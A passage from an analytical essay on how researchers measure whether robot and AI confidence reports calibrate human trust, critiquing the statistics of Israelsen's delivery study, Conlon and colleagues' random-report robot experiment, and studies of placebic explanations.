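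The developers' argument also assumes that a presence effect would have been larger than the rise they found. They give no evidence for this, and a line or two of text may well reassure people only slightly. If a weak presence effect is as likely as calibration to produce a small rise, the rise gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

An imprecise questionnaire could also make a larger effect look small. Random error in people's answers widens the spread of scores, so the measured effect size is the true one multiplied by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability (the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people). With a reliability of 0.5, a true effect of 0.30 would appear as about 0.21.

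The timing of the questionnaire matters too. Israelsen measured trust in follow-up surveys. Wischnewski and colleagues cite one study in which ratings taken during the interaction reflected trust better than a rating at the end. They also cite a study by Lee and Moray in which the most recent events affected trust most. A dispatcher whose last two deliveries ended in capture might give the truck a low rating even if the reports had raised her trust earlier.

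Some evidence weighs against blaming the questionnaire. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes work by McGrath and colleagues on a 12-item trust questionnaire and a three-item version of it. Scores on both changed when experimenters changed how trustworthy a system was, so a good questionnaire can detect such differences. The published summaries don't make clear whether Israelsen used one as sensitive.

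Another possible cause is that participants in every group watched the same truck succeed and fail. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people's trust in a prediction model depended substantially on its stated and observed accuracy, and very little on the confidence scores attached to individual predictions.

A simple model shows how shared experience could hide a presence effect. Let a supervisor's trust be a weighted average of her first impression and the success rate she has observed, and let the first impression count for as much as 10 observed runs. Suppose that merely seeing reports raises the first impression from 0.50 to 0.75. After 40 observed runs, the first impression makes up only 10/50 of her trust, so the difference between the groups has shrunk from 0.25 to 0.05. A survey at the end would find a small rise, although the presence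 effect was large at the start. Trust in both groups would also be close to the truck's overall success rate, but the truck's results would have put it there, not the reports. (Participants who cancelled many runs would have seen fewer results and converged more slowly.)

### What an average can hide

A Cohen's *d* of 0.2 means that two groups' averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within a group. If the scores follow bell curves, a random person from the higher group outscores a random person from the lower group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups had the same average.

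The size of *d* depends on how much trust ratings vary as well as on how much the average rises. A rise of 0.05 gives a *d* of 0.2 if the standard deviation is 0.25, but 0.5 if it is 0.10. Reports that raise trust by the same amount can therefore seem more effective among people whose ratings are similar. Because *d* contains no information about the robot's ability, no value of *d* can show that trust is calibrated.

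Suppose a robot does equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, and succeeds on 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. One group of supervisors sees no reports, a second sees an uninformative label such as "self-check complete" before every task, and a third sees informative reports.

| | No report | Empty label | Informative report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust on easy tasks | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
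| Trust on hard tasks | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Average trust | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Rise compared with no report | – | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cohen's *d*, if the standard deviation is 0.25 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mean gap between trust and ability | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Slope of trust on ability | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |

The label and the informative reports raise average trust by the same amount. The label makes supervisors trust the robot slightly more on every task, which brings their trust closer to the robot's ability on easy tasks but further from it on hard ones. The informative reports raise trust by 0.30 on easy tasks and lower it by 0.20 on hard ones. These large changes mostly cancel out in the average, so a small *d* does not even show that the reports had little influence.

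An experimenter has to compare trust with the robot's ability separately for easy and hard tasks. Knowing the robot's overall success rate wouldn't help, because it succeeds on 60% of all tasks and average trust is 0.55 in both groups, so both groups look almost perfectly calibrated.

### Measures that can reveal calibration

According to Wischnewski and colleagues, researchers most often test calibration by checking whether people trust a reliable system more than an unreliable one. This is better than an overall average, but it only shows whether people rank the systems correctly, and they may still trust both far too much.

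The slope of trust on ability shows how strongly trust responds to a change in what the robot can do. With two levels of ability, it is the difference in trust divided by the difference in ability:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{0.80-0.30}{0.90-0.30} = 0.83$$

This is the slope for the informative reports. It is 0 for the empty label because trust is the same on both kinds of task. Perfect calibration gives a slope of 1. A slope above 1 means people overreact. Merritt and colleagues noted this danger when they used a similar measure called trust sensitivity.

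Some researchers use the correlation between trust and ability instead, but a correlation does not measure how much trust changes. A supervisor whose trust was 0.50 on every hard task and 0.51 on every easy one would have a perfect correlation but a slope of less than 0.02. The slope, in turn, does not measure the overall level of trust. Someone who trusted the robot at 1.00 on easy tasks and 0.40 on hard ones would have a slope of exactly 1 but would overtrust it by 0.10 on every task.

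The mean gap between trust and success rate takes the level of trust into account. For the empty label, trust is 0.35 too low on easy tasks and 0.25 too high on hard ones, so the mean gap is 0.30. For the informative reports, the gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the mean is 0.05. The average has to ignore the direction of each error, because otherwise overtrust on hard tasks cancels undertrust on easy ones and both groups get −0.05.

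Israelsen and colleagues recommend the Brier score for checking the machine's confidence. It can also check the supervisor's trust if we treat each trust rating as a forecast of success. Lower scores are better, and the expected scores are 0.25 with no report, 0.24 with the empty label and 0.16 with the informative reports. The label improves the score slightly because it raised trust a little, and trust had started just below the robot's overall success rate.

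Both the gap and the Brier score require trust and ability to be on the same scale, but a rating of 5 out of 7 on a questionnaire doesn't mean a 71% chance of success. Some evidence supports treating trust ratings as close to estimates of accuracy. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), participants rated their trust in each of 15 predictions by an AI system and estimated its accuracy. Trust and estimated accuracy correlated at 0.87, and on a scale from 0 to 1 they averaged 0.70 and 0.72. An experimenter can avoid the conversion by asking, "Out of 10 runs like this one, how many would the robot complete?"

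A general trust score is harder to interpret. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) used surveys about biometric payments and police facial recognition to try to work out what scores on one such questionnaire mean. They argue that moderate to high trust is usually a better target than complete trust, and that any score needs to be interpreted in context. That context has to include the system's ability, because moderate trust would be too low for the robot on easy tasks and too high on hard ones.

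Signal detection theory offers a way to measure calibration through behaviour. It separates a person's ability to tell good cases from bad ones from her general readiness to say yes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use it to study how people take advice from AI systems. The same method works for approving robot runs. The hit rate *H* is the share of runs that would succeed that the supervisor approves, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of runs that would fail that she approves. Then

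$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right]$$

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Sensitivity, *d′* (pronounced "d-prime" and unrelated to Cohen's *d*), is 0 if she approves good and bad runs equally often. The bias, *c*, is negative if she tends to approve and positive if she tends to cancel.

In the example, if supervisors approve runs in proportion to their trust, those with informative reports approve 80% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. Out of 100 tasks, 60 would succeed, of which 45 are easy and 15 are hard. These supervisors approve 36 of those 45 easy tasks and, on average, 4.5 of the 15 hard ones, for a hit rate of 67.5%. The same calculation for the 40 tasks that would fail gives a false-alarm rate of about 36%.

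| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity, *d′* | Bias, *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Empty label | 55% | 55% | 0 | −0.13 |
| Informative report | 67.5% | 36% | 0.81 | −0.05 |

The empty label changes only the bias, while the informative reports raise sensitivity. Even a supervisor who approved every easy task and no hard ones would have a *d′* of only about 1.8, because some easy tasks fail and some hard ones succeed by chance.

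Berger and colleagues applied their model to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions. When people disagreed with the AI system, they switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of the cases where it was wrong. These overall rates correspond to a *d′* of roughly 0.4 and a *c* of roughly 0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to switch. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses closely related measures. Its over-reliance rate is the false-alarm rate, and its under-reliance rate is one minus the hit rate.

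A single sensitivity score may still combine different reactions to favourable and unfavourable reports. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) distinguishes a person's response to an alarm from her response when the system indicates that all is well, and notes that the two are somewhat independent. A supervisor might cancel whenever the report reads "bad" but ignore it when it reads "good". An experimenter would need to analyse favourable and unfavourable reports separately to detect this.

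### Why questionnaires and behaviour can disagree

The delivery experiment found a strong effect on performance and a weak one on trust. There are good reasons to expect this difference, so it need not mean that the results contradict each other or that one of the measures failed.

A questionnaire usually measures trust in the machine in general, while an approval concerns a particular run. In the worked example, the informative reports barely change average trust but completely change which tasks supervisors favour. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make this distinction in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies of AI advice. They conclude that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on advice appropriately, since a user can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with her.

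Another reason is that people approve or cancel depending on whether their trust passes a threshold. If a supervisor should approve only when the chance of success exceeds 70%, a rise in trust from 0.50 to 0.65 changes none of her decisions, while a rise from 0.69 to 0.71 changes them all. The threshold also depends on the stakes, and a supervisor may approve a run she doubts because she has no other way to deliver the parcel.

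The questionnaire may also measure trust in the wrong thing. Reports that correctly warn of failure could make a supervisor trust the reports more and the truck less. A single question about trust in "the system" would combine these two changes, which might cancel out.

Behaviour is still an imperfect substitute. Raees and Papangelis point out that agreement with correct advice may be a coincidence. A dispatcher who approves a delivery rated "good" might have approved it from the map alone. Most studies in their review therefore ask people to decide before they see the advice and again afterwards. Researchers can then count how often people correct a mistake after good advice, and how often they keep a correct answer despite bad advice. However, people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it.

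### Better arguments from the same experiment

The performance result gives the developers a stronger case. An empty label can't help participants tell promising runs from risky ones, so if reports improved their choices, the reports' content must have mattered.

This argument holds when indiscriminate approval leads to poor results. In the previous section's invented example, approving every delivery scored far worse than cancelling every delivery, so a label that only made people approve more often would lower their scores.

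The argument fails if most deliveries are worth approving and people are too cautious. Under the same scoring (1 point for a success, −3 for a capture and −0.2 for a cancellation), a truck that succeeded on 80% of deliveries of every kind would earn an average of 0.2 points per approved delivery, while each cancellation would lose 0.2. A group that approved half the deliveries would average 0 points. If an empty label led the group to approve three-quarters, its average would rise to 0.1, even though nobody had become better at choosing which deliveries to approve.

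Something similar can happen with real advice. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 51% of the time on their own, while the AI system was right 87% of the time. In the model, accepting more of its advice would have made them considerably more accurate, even if they had become no better at telling good advice from bad.

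If the average delivery was not worth approving, the performance result is good evidence against a pure presence effect. The difficulty of the task and the heavy penalty for capture make that more plausible. Difficulty therefore supports the argument from performance better than it supports the argument from trust. Hit rates and false-alarm rates for each group would settle the question, because a mere shift towards approval would raise both.

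The group that saw both reports performed better and trusted the truck slightly more than the groups that saw only one. Since all of these groups had an assurance on their screens, this is further evidence that its presence wasn't all that mattered.

The control is only partial, though. Two ratings may look more thorough than one and so reassure people more, whatever the ratings are. The second report also added information, so comparing one report with two can't separate the effect of more information from the effect of more assurances. A better test would show every participant two ratings and make one or both meaningless for some groups.

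Even if both arguments succeed, they don't rule out that participants were just following the reports. A participant could have earned a good score by approving whenever the rating was high, without learning anything about the truck or the roads. The groups with a single report could have done the same with less information.

### An experiment that separates the responses

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a common test for appropriate trust. It counts trust as appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so the experimenter changes how trustworthy the system is and measures how much people rely on it. This rules out a pure presence effect, which wouldn't change with the system's ability. But if an accurate report is on the screen, changing the system's ability also changes the report, so people who blindly follow reports will pass the test.

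A better experiment would compare no report, an uninformative report and an accurate report, and each condition would include runs with a high chance of success and runs with a low one. The experimenter can set these chances in a simulator. For the uninformative report, the experimenter would choose "good" or "bad" at random, so that each appeared equally often on both kinds of run. Participants would estimate the chance of success before each decision, so the experiment would measure trust as well as reliance.

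A simple model of the results is

$$T = b + pS + fR + aQ$$

Here *T* is trust on a run and *b* is the baseline. *S* is 1 if any report appears and 0 if none does. *R* is +1 for a favourable report, −1 for an unfavourable one and 0 for no report. *Q* is +1 for a high-ability run and −1 for a low-ability one. The coefficients *p*, *f* and *a* measure the presence effect, report-following and ability tracking. When reports are accurate, *R* always equals *Q*, so we can estimate only the sum of *f* and *a* from those runs. Random reports don't depend on ability, so they let us estimate *f* and *a* separately.

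| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Average trust with random reports, minus average trust with none | Presence effect |
| Trust after "good", minus trust after "bad", on random reports for runs of equal ability | Report-following |
| Trust on easy runs, minus trust on hard runs, after the same random report | Ability tracking |
| Mean gap with accurate reports, compared with the other conditions | Improvement in calibration |

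In the worked example, supervisors without reports trusted the robot equally on easy and hard tasks, so they showed no ability tracking. Supervisors who received informative reports may simply have been following them, with *p* = 0.05 and *f* = 0.25. If so, random reports would produce trust of 0.80 after "good" and 0.30 after "bad", regardless of task difficulty. Average trust would still be 0.55, but the mean gap would return to 0.30, the same as with no reports.

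The supervisors might instead have used accurate reports to learn which tasks were hard. An experimenter could test this by giving supervisors accurate reports for a while and then switching to random ones without warning. Supervisors who had learned which tasks were hard would still trust the robot more on easy tasks, while those who had only followed the reports would not.

Participants in the random condition who see many results may notice that the reports are useless and stop following them, so their early responses are the most informative. People may also react more strongly to "bad" than to "good", which would lower average trust and could hide a presence effect. A group that sees a constant, neutral message would guard against this.

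Claiming that there is no presence effect requires its own statistical test. If a comparison between an empty label and no report is not significant, the effect may be absent, or the experiment may have been too small to find it. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* calls treating such a result as "no effect" a fundamental misinterpretation. *Making 'null effects' informative* adds that no statistical procedure can confirm a difference of exactly zero without measuring the whole population. Researchers can, however, show that any effect is too small to matter.

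The usual method is an equivalence test, which *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains for psychologists. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect that would matter, preferably before collecting data. For a presence effect, this could be the smallest rise in trust that would noticeably change approvals. If the limit is a *d* of 0.2, the researcher runs two tests, one for whether the effect is above −0.2 and one for whether it is below +0.2. If both are significant, the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. With the usual 5% error rate for each test, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies between the limits.

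An experiment the size of Israelsen's could not pass this test. With 64 people in each group, the 90% confidence interval extends about 0.29 on either side of the estimate, so it would include effects larger than 0.2 even if the observed difference were zero. Each group would need about 430 people to have an 80% chance of passing when the true effect is zero. A limit of 0.5 would require only about 70 per group, but passing would not rule out a presence effect more than twice as large as the one in the worked example.

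## What happened when a robot's confidence reports were random?

In the 2022 robot experiment by Conlon and colleagues, participants tended to follow a confidence report even when a computer had picked it at random. The experiment included computed reports, random reports and tasks with no report, so its conditions could separate a presence effect, report-following and ability tracking. Conlon and colleagues tested only some of the comparisons, but their published figures allow rough answers to some of the others.

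### The task and its payment rule

Conlon and colleagues recruited 155 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person had to get a simulated robot to a goal on a grid 31 squares wide and 8 high. The map was dark except for the area around the robot and the squares it had already explored. At any moment, participants could drive the robot by hand, one square at a time, or let it drive itself. They could also abort the task.

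The grid contained three hazards. Obstacles blocked the way. Debris knocked the robot into a random neighbouring square, but only when it was driving itself. Craters ended the task in failure whoever was driving. A careful participant could therefore get past most trouble by driving the robot manually, but doing so cost money.

Participants began each task with 5 bonus points. They lost all 5 if the robot fell into a crater, 3 if they aborted, and 0.1 for every move they made by hand. If the goal was 30 squares away, they would lose 3 points by driving the whole distance by hand, the same as by aborting. They lost nothing if the robot arrived on automatic, so leaving it on automatic gave a higher expected score than either alternative whenever its chance of success was above 40%.

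### Two kinds of report and two kinds of driving

Conlon and colleagues randomly assigned each participant a robot that gave either computed or random confidence reports. The computed reports came from 100 simulated runs on the same map, scored and labelled much as described earlier. The random reports used the same five labels, from "very bad" to "very good", each with equal probability. Random reports were not always wrong. On a map where the robot should have reported "very good", a random report was still favourable two times in five.

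They also varied how well the robot drove. The good driver always followed its plan, while the other followed it on half its moves, on average, and chose a random direction on the rest. Participants didn't know which driver they had, and all of them had practised with a good one first.

According to Conlon and colleagues' description of the method, the simulations used the full plan for both drivers. If so, the computed reports reflected the difficulty of the map but not the erratic driving, and the half-random robot was overconfident even when its reports were computed. It is therefore safer to call these reports "computed" than "accurate".

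Every participant also did a set of tasks without reports. The published totals fit eight tasks per person, four with reports and four without. That would make 1,240 tasks, and the largest analysis covers 1,237. By the same arithmetic, about 71 people were in the computed-report group and 84 in the random-report group. Each participant probably saw only four reports, which is very little evidence for detecting that they were random.

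### Failures fell, but trust barely rose

The table gives the main results. Cramér's V measures how strongly two sets of categories are related, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one.

| Comparison | Measure | Result | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed reports or none | Failures | Fewer with reports, *p* < 0.0001 | *V* = 0.22 |
| Computed reports or none | Trust in the robot's capability | Slightly higher with reports, *p* = 0.06 | *d* ≈ 0.13, calculated from the *t* value |
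| Computed reports or none | Trust in the robot's reliability | Slightly higher with reports, *p* = 0.25 | *d* ≈ 0.05, calculated from the *t* value |
| Good or half-random driving | Failures | Fewer with good driving, *p* < 0.0001 | *V* = 0.35 |
| Good or half-random driving | Trust in the robot's reliability | Much higher with good driving, *p* < 0.0001 | *d* = 1.0 |
| Good or half-random driving | Trust in the robot's capability | Much higher with good driving, *p* < 0.0001 | *d* = 1.13 |

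The effect of computed reports on failures may be smaller than it appears in the table. The published chi-squared value of 19.8 for 904 tasks implies a *V* of about 0.15, not 0.22. The test also treats tasks done by the same person as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Some of the fall in failures came with a rise in aborted tasks, which Conlon and colleagues attribute to people getting an idea from the reports of how hard the task was. Aborting a run that would have failed was still a good decision because it saved 2 points.

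Conlon and colleagues don't give effect sizes for the small rises in trust, so the values in the table come from a standard approximation, *d* ≈ 2*t*/√df, where df is the degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent data a test has. For capability, *t* was 1.55 with 599 degrees of freedom, which gives 0.13, and for reliability, *t* was 0.66, which gives 0.05. Allowing for the probable group sizes lowers the capability figure to 0.11 but doesn't change the reliability figure.

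The tests of driving quality have more than 1,000 degrees of freedom, which is suspiciously high. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire once after each set of four tasks, so 155 people would have completed about 310 questionnaires. The analysis probably counted each questionnaire four times, once for every task in the set.

Counting every rating four times leaves *d* unchanged but doubles *t*. Halving the *t* values for the reports gives *p* values of about 0.22 for capability and 0.37 for reliability, so the evidence for any rise in trust is weaker than it looks. With about 71 ratings after computed reports and 155 without reports, the 95% confidence interval for the capability effect runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.4. The effect of driving quality is large enough to remain clearly significant after the same correction.

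The trust test was also one-tailed, so it could detect only a rise in trust. It seems to have compared the computed-report group with everyone's ratings without reports, including the random-report group's. If the computed-report group happened to have 5 percentage points more good drivers, that alone would raise its average trust by a *d* of about 0.05, as much as the whole effect on reliability ratings. Comparing each person's ratings with and without reports would have avoided this problem, because each person kept the same kind of driver.

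### Participants shifted control to match the report

Conlon and colleagues also measured reliance by counting who made each move. Their measure, called control proportion, is

$$\text{control proportion} = \frac{a_{\text{robot}}-a_{\text{participant}}}{a_{\text{robot}}+a_{\text{participant}}}$$

where the two *a* terms are the numbers of moves made by the robot and by the participant. It is +1 if the robot made every move, −1 if the participant did, and 0 if they made equal numbers. If the robot made 24 moves and the participant 8, the control proportion is 16/32, or 0.5.

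Participants drove more by hand after "very bad" and "bad" reports than after "fair", "good" and "very good" ones. The tests found no other differences between labels, so participants seem to have treated the five-point scale roughly as two categories, one for taking over and one for letting the robot drive.

The same pattern appeared when Conlon and colleagues analysed only the computed reports, though none of these seems to have been "fair". That analysis doesn't show whether participants were following the reports or responding to the robot's actual ability, since a participant who took over after a "bad" report may have seen craters ahead.

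Conlon and colleagues analyzed all the reports together, including the random ones, and found that participants tended to follow the report "regardless of its accuracy". They sensibly concluded that a robot needs to assess itself accurately. But they did not publish a separate test of the random reports, so this tendency could in principle have come entirely from the computed ones.

Their figures suggest that it didn't. Each analysis produced an *F* statistic, which compares the differences between labels with the variation within them. The published notation is garbled, but the values appear to be 29.04 for the computed reports and 52.57 for all reports. Given the task counts estimated above, the label accounted for about 24% of the variation in control proportion among the computed reports and 26% among all reports. More than half of all reports were random, so if participants had ignored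 the random ones, the label's share should have fallen to roughly 6%.

This rough reconstruction assumes that the computed reports were spread fairly evenly over their four labels, and it doesn't rule out that participants also responded somewhat to the terrain. Still, it supports the observation that participants followed random reports, perhaps about as readily as computed ones.

Before starting, participants read what each label meant and took a quiz on the instructions. They had no reason to suspect that the reports were random. Each participant saw so few reports that the experiment shows only how people respond at first.

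One weakness of control proportion as a measure of reliance is that it counts moves instead of distance. The half-random robot needs about twice as many moves as a good driver to cover open ground. If it and the participant each drove 15 squares, the robot would make about 30 moves and the participant 15, for a control proportion of 0.33 instead of 0. This could make people seem to rely more on the worse driver. The problem matters less when comparing labels within the random-report group, because the labels were assigned regardless of the driver.

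Conlon and colleagues noticed that participants still used automatic control, though much less, after "bad" and "very bad" reports. They suggest studying whether showing a report biases people towards automation. The payment rule offers a simpler explanation for some of this. Suppose a successful run takes 30 moves and a failed one ends in a crater after 15. Under the study's rewards and cut-points, a "bad" report would then cover chances of success from about 19% to 50%. Above 40%, automatic control was better than aborting or driving the whole way by hand, so it was sometimes the best choice after a "bad" report.

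### Driving quality changed trust ratings more than reports did

The questionnaire results show that trust tracked the robot's ability, with participants trusting the good driver far more than the half-random one. They could not have learned the difference from the random reports, or from the computed reports if the simulations ignored the erratic driving, so they must have learned it largely by watching the robot. The practice round may have exaggerated the gap in trust, because a robot that wanders looks worse to someone who has just used one that doesn't.

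The reports may still have had a considerable influence. Half-random driving is a drastic fault, and participants watched it over several tasks before they rated the robot. The reports also changed from task to task, so favourable and unfavourable ones could cancel out in an average rating, as in the earlier worked example. The control data, which link each choice to a particular report, show a much stronger response.

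Participants' ratings of the robot therefore depended mainly on how it drove, while their decisions about who should drive depended on what it reported. Conlon and colleagues don't say whether participants also took control more often from the bad driver, so it's unclear how much experience influenced those decisions.

The experiment provides much less evidence about a presence effect. Conlon and colleagues plotted the average trust ratings for random reports but didn't test them against the ratings without reports. The small difference between computed reports and no reports makes a large presence effect less likely but doesn't rule one out, because unfavourable reports could have offset any reassurance.

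Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*. They asked 112 online participants to judge robots on 16 household tasks, such as moving a pot from a sink to a stove. Before each task, participants saw zero to four pieces of information: the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely way of failing, and the same two facts about a similar task. The number of pieces explained less than 1% of the variation in how comfortable participants would be with the robot doing the task in their home, but their trust rose with the success rate they were shown.

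This fits a weak effect from merely having a report and a real response to what the report said. But every success rate came from real tests, including those that Sheidlower and colleagues presented as the robot's own estimates, so we can't tell from the study whether people were following the reports or tracking the robot's actual ability.

### Why did the reports barely change trust ratings?

Conlon and colleagues attribute the small differences in trust partly to their questionnaire. They used the part of the Multidimensional Measure of Trust that measures reliability and capability. They assumed that participants would count the quality of the robot's self-assessment as part of its performance, but participants may have considered only how well it drove.

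Conlon and colleagues asked only about trust in the robot's performance, so they may have missed an effect on moral trust. The full measure covers both, and moral trust includes honesty, according to the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024). Someone who noticed that a capable robot kept giving false reports might rate its driving highly and its honesty poorly.

Their explanation differs from that of Israelsen and colleagues, who later took a small rise in trust in the delivery experiment as a sign of calibration and cited the robot study as having "similar findings". Both studies did find a small rise, but an insensitive questionnaire would produce the same result whether or not trust was calibrated. People followed the robot's reports regardless of accuracy, which counts against reading the study as simple support for calibrated trust.

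### The conference paper and the hardware demonstration

Israelsen and colleagues cite a second paper on the same experiment, *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), presented at a robotics conference later that year. Its abstract reports better performance, informed choices about when to use automatic control, and "increased trust", but omits the earlier paper's caveat that the increase in trust was not significant. Israelsen and colleagues mention that the study compared computed reports with random ones, but neither their paper nor the abstract gives the result.

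Conlon's project page, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, goes further and describes participants' trust as "calibrated with the agent's capabilities". The large effect of driving quality partly supports that description, since people trusted the better robot more. But it doesn't show that the reports produced the calibration, because a person who ignored every report and watched the robot drive could have given the same ratings.

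Israelsen and colleagues also support their interpretation by citing the 2024 paper on robots that reassess themselves during a task. Besides technical tests, that paper describes ten demonstration runs with a real wheeled robot in a laboratory. In each run, a cardboard box blocked the robot's path. The robot stopped, simulated the rest of the task and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor then steered it around the box remotely and handed back control. The robot reassessed itself, reported "very good confidence" and drove on to the goal.

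The demonstration shows that the method can run on a physical robot and change its report in time for someone to act on it. It provides almost no evidence about trust. The supervisor was Conlon, the paper's first author, who knew how the system worked and what the reports were supposed to mean. The demonstration included no trust questionnaire, no group without reports and no false report. The right decision was also obvious, because the robot could not get past the box without help. Conlon and colleagues call the demonstration a proof of concept and say that full studies with human participants are still needed.

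Israelsen and colleagues may have meant a different study. They describe physical consequences of success and failure and mention search tasks, which sounds more like *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, in which 21 people used a real ground robot to explore an area while they did other work. The project summary gives no results. The group also ran a study at the Mars Desert Research Station, reported in *Competency-Aware Collaborative Robotic Surface Exploration* (Conlon, Sawicki and colleagues, 2025). The University of Colorado Boulder (2024) describes a two-week mission there with a crew of six and a 30-pound robot. A crew of six can show whether reports are practical to use in a spacesuit, but detecting an effect on trust as small as the one in the 2022 experiment would take hundreds of people.

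## Do assurances raise trust when they carry no information?

The robot experiment provides only weak evidence about presence effects. Better evidence comes from experiments with other kinds of assurance, such as an empty reason, an uninformative explanation, a false claim that an AI was helping, or a certificate. Some of these assurances raised people's expectations or their ratings of the system. Effects on behavior were smaller and less consistent, and several experiments from 2025 and 2026 found no rise in trust or satisfaction.

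### An empty reason at a copying machine

Much of this research goes back to an experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter sat near a copying machine in a New York university library, waited until someone was about to use it, and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, some also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and some heard an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). Langer and colleagues called the empty reason "placebic" information, since everyone at a copying machine has to make copies.

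The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Big favour | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

An empty reason worked as well as a real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when it was big. Langer and colleagues concluded that people agree out of habit to minor requests that come with a reason, and pay attention to the reason only when agreeing would be a burden. If supervisors behave the same way, an empty report might persuade them to approve a low-stakes run but make no difference when the robot could be wrecked.

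The evidence is weaker than the paper's fame suggests. *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a blog post, counted 1,514 citations of the paper, including some quite uncritical ones. Yet for small favours, 14 of 15 people agreed when given the empty reason, compared with 9 of 15 given no reason, a difference of five people. The published test compared no reason with the empty and real reasons combined. An exact test of the empty reason alone against no reason gives *p* = 0.08. The empty reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points for small favours and did not raise it for big ones, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference between those two effects runs from about −3 to 70 points. One of the two experimenters also knew what the team expected to find.

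Folkes (1985) repeated the procedure in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* and found that the kind of reason affected how often people agreed. People must therefore have been paying some attention to what they heard.

The result is also hard to apply to robots. Langer and colleagues measured compliance, and people can let a stranger go first without judging whether the stranger is competent. Agreeing to a big favour also took more effort than refusing it, but a robot's supervisor can approve a run with one click, and the effort lies in studying the map. A busy supervisor might therefore approve a risky run without thinking.

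Repetition could make people more likely to trust empty assurances. Langer and colleagues expected people to respond more automatically to familiar forms of communication, so they posted a pointless questionnaire to 40 physicians and 40 people picked from the telephone directory. The physicians returned 55% of the questionnaires when the covering letter had what the team considered a normal form, and 32% when it did not. The team did not expect the form to matter in the other group, which returned 20% with the normal form and 37% without it. It is plausible that people who read many confidence reports would also respond to them automatically, but this study is weak support because each percentage is based on only about 20 people.

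### Explanations that explain nothing

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested empty explanations in software. Thirty people used a diet app to plan a day's meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, which included how certain the system was, and ten saw empty ("placebic") ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

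| | No explanation | Placebic explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agreed strongly | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Both the questionnaire and the lunch choices therefore point to a presence effect. Eiband and colleagues rightly ran no significance tests on such small groups. They chose a low-risk task to match the small favour at the copying machine.

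Another problem is that one of the placebic explanations contained a claim about the recommendation that the group without explanations did not see. The claim was that users would get the best result with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it, which gives no grounds for the recommendation. Three of the people who turned down the salad mentioned that the algorithm had promised a better result, so some of the apparent presence effect may have been report-following.

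Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, ran a larger test with 189 people, divided equally among the same three conditions. Participants chose the best age for imaginary Americans to start claiming a state pension. In a practice round, everyone saw the correct ages after answering. One group also read useful explanations, for example that people with long lives should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another read explanations that only restated the answer, for example that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual".

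In a test without help, the average error was 2.87 years for people who had seen no explanations, 3.05 for those who had seen empty ones and 2.52 for those who had seen useful ones. An equivalence test showed that the average errors of the first two groups differed by less than half a year. The empty explanations also did not make people significantly more satisfied with the practice round, although Shymanski and colleagues had predicted they would.

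However, people were equally satisfied with the software agent whether its explanations were useful or empty. Shymanski and colleagues had no satisfaction ratings from the group without explanations, because that group never met the agent, so this result doesn't show whether the mere presence of explanations raises satisfaction. But a questionnaire can evidently miss a difference in content that clearly affects performance. They also measured satisfaction instead of trust, and a person may enjoy working with an agent without being willing to depend on it.

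An explanation can also make people less likely to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers with the help of an AI's prediction. Some saw "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI had reached its answer. Fewer of these people followed the AI. Unlike a bare prediction, an assurance gives a sceptical reader something to disagree with.

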